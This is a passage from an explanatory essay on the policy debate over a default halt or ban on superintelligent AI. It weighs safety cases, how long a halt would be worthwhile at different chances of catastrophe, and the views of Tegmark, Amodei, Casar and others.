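Supporters of a default halt reply that the rule should stop a dangerous technology for as long as nobody can show that it is safe, so a long halt would mean the rule is working as intended. Tegmark said that if a company could not make a convincing case that its system would not, for instance, overthrow the government, the regulator should answer "reject, come back when you can". Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that developers can write watertight safety cases for very advanced models before training them. She concludes that pauses will probably be necessary, but does not claim to know how long they would last.

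This answer is right, since people don't call drug law a ban on medicine even though most experimental drugs fail their trials. But it does not show that a halt is worthwhile however long it lasts. In the earlier illustrative figures, continuing development carries a one-time risk of a billion deaths, while halting it leads to 100,000 deaths each year. Dividing the expected deaths from continuing by the yearly deaths from halting gives the longest halt, in years, that would save lives overall.

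| Chance of catastrophe if work continues now | Longest worthwhile halt, if it removes all the risk | If it removes half the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 weeks | Under 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 years | 5 years |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 years | 500 years |

For someone who believes the top line, nearly any default halt lasts too long, and the fear that it might become permanent is a decisive objection. Someone who believes the bottom line would consider a halt of several decades a small loss. People who give great weight to future generations would accept far longer halts. Barnett cites an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction could be worth a delay of ten million years, though Barnett doubts the assumptions behind it.

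The benefits lost in each year of a halt also depend on what it covers. Tegmark wants development to continue on AI tools that people can control, such as self-driving cars and programs that predict protein shapes, and would gladly wait 20 years instead of three for superintelligence. If such tools could deliver half of the medical benefits, every period in the table would double. Ball doubts that a law could separate these tools from superintelligence. He thought that by about 2030 an AI system might outperform people at mathematics, law and programming without posing the dangers Tegmark fears, and that a ban on superintelligence would probably prohibit it.

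Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a halt: authoritarian rivals, the benefits of AI and his belief that safe development is possible. The first would no longer apply if every country halted together, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause in that case. If he would not, he is relying on the other two reasons, and he disagrees with supporters of a halt mostly about how dangerous AI is.

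His promise to stop if he came to believe that safe development was impossible concedes the principle behind a default halt, but only in the extreme case. Hastings-Woodhouse would stop at the next checkpoint until the project had reason to believe that safe development was possible. Proof that safe AI is impossible may be as hard to obtain as proof that a model is safe. His condition for stopping might therefore never be met, and his promise would then have the same fault as a halt that could never be lifted.

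Greg Casar, the bill's sponsor in the House of Representatives, thinks that slowing down is not enough. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote in reply to Amodei's November essay, as Common Dreams reported. Sanders compared the industry to a driver heading for a cliff who only eases off the accelerator. Häggström adds that the driver is in thick fog and does not know where the edge is. If the danger begins at some level of capability, slowing down only delays the point at which a company reaches it.

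Whether that is an argument for a ban depends on what happens in the extra time. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei said in September that slowing down would be worthwhile only if companies used the time, and he named operations, alignment, testing and the study of models' internal workings as priorities. If that work succeeds, the company reaches the dangerous level with safeguards it would otherwise have lacked. If it fails, slowing down has only postponed the disaster, and Casar is right. A gate at the dangerous level covers both possibilities, because it lets the company continue only if the work has succeeded.

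Casar's sentence would fit such a gate quite well. A system shown to be controllable would not be "too powerful for humans to control", so the ban he describes would not apply to it. His bill is stricter, because its ban on superintelligence would apply even to a developer with excellent evidence of control.
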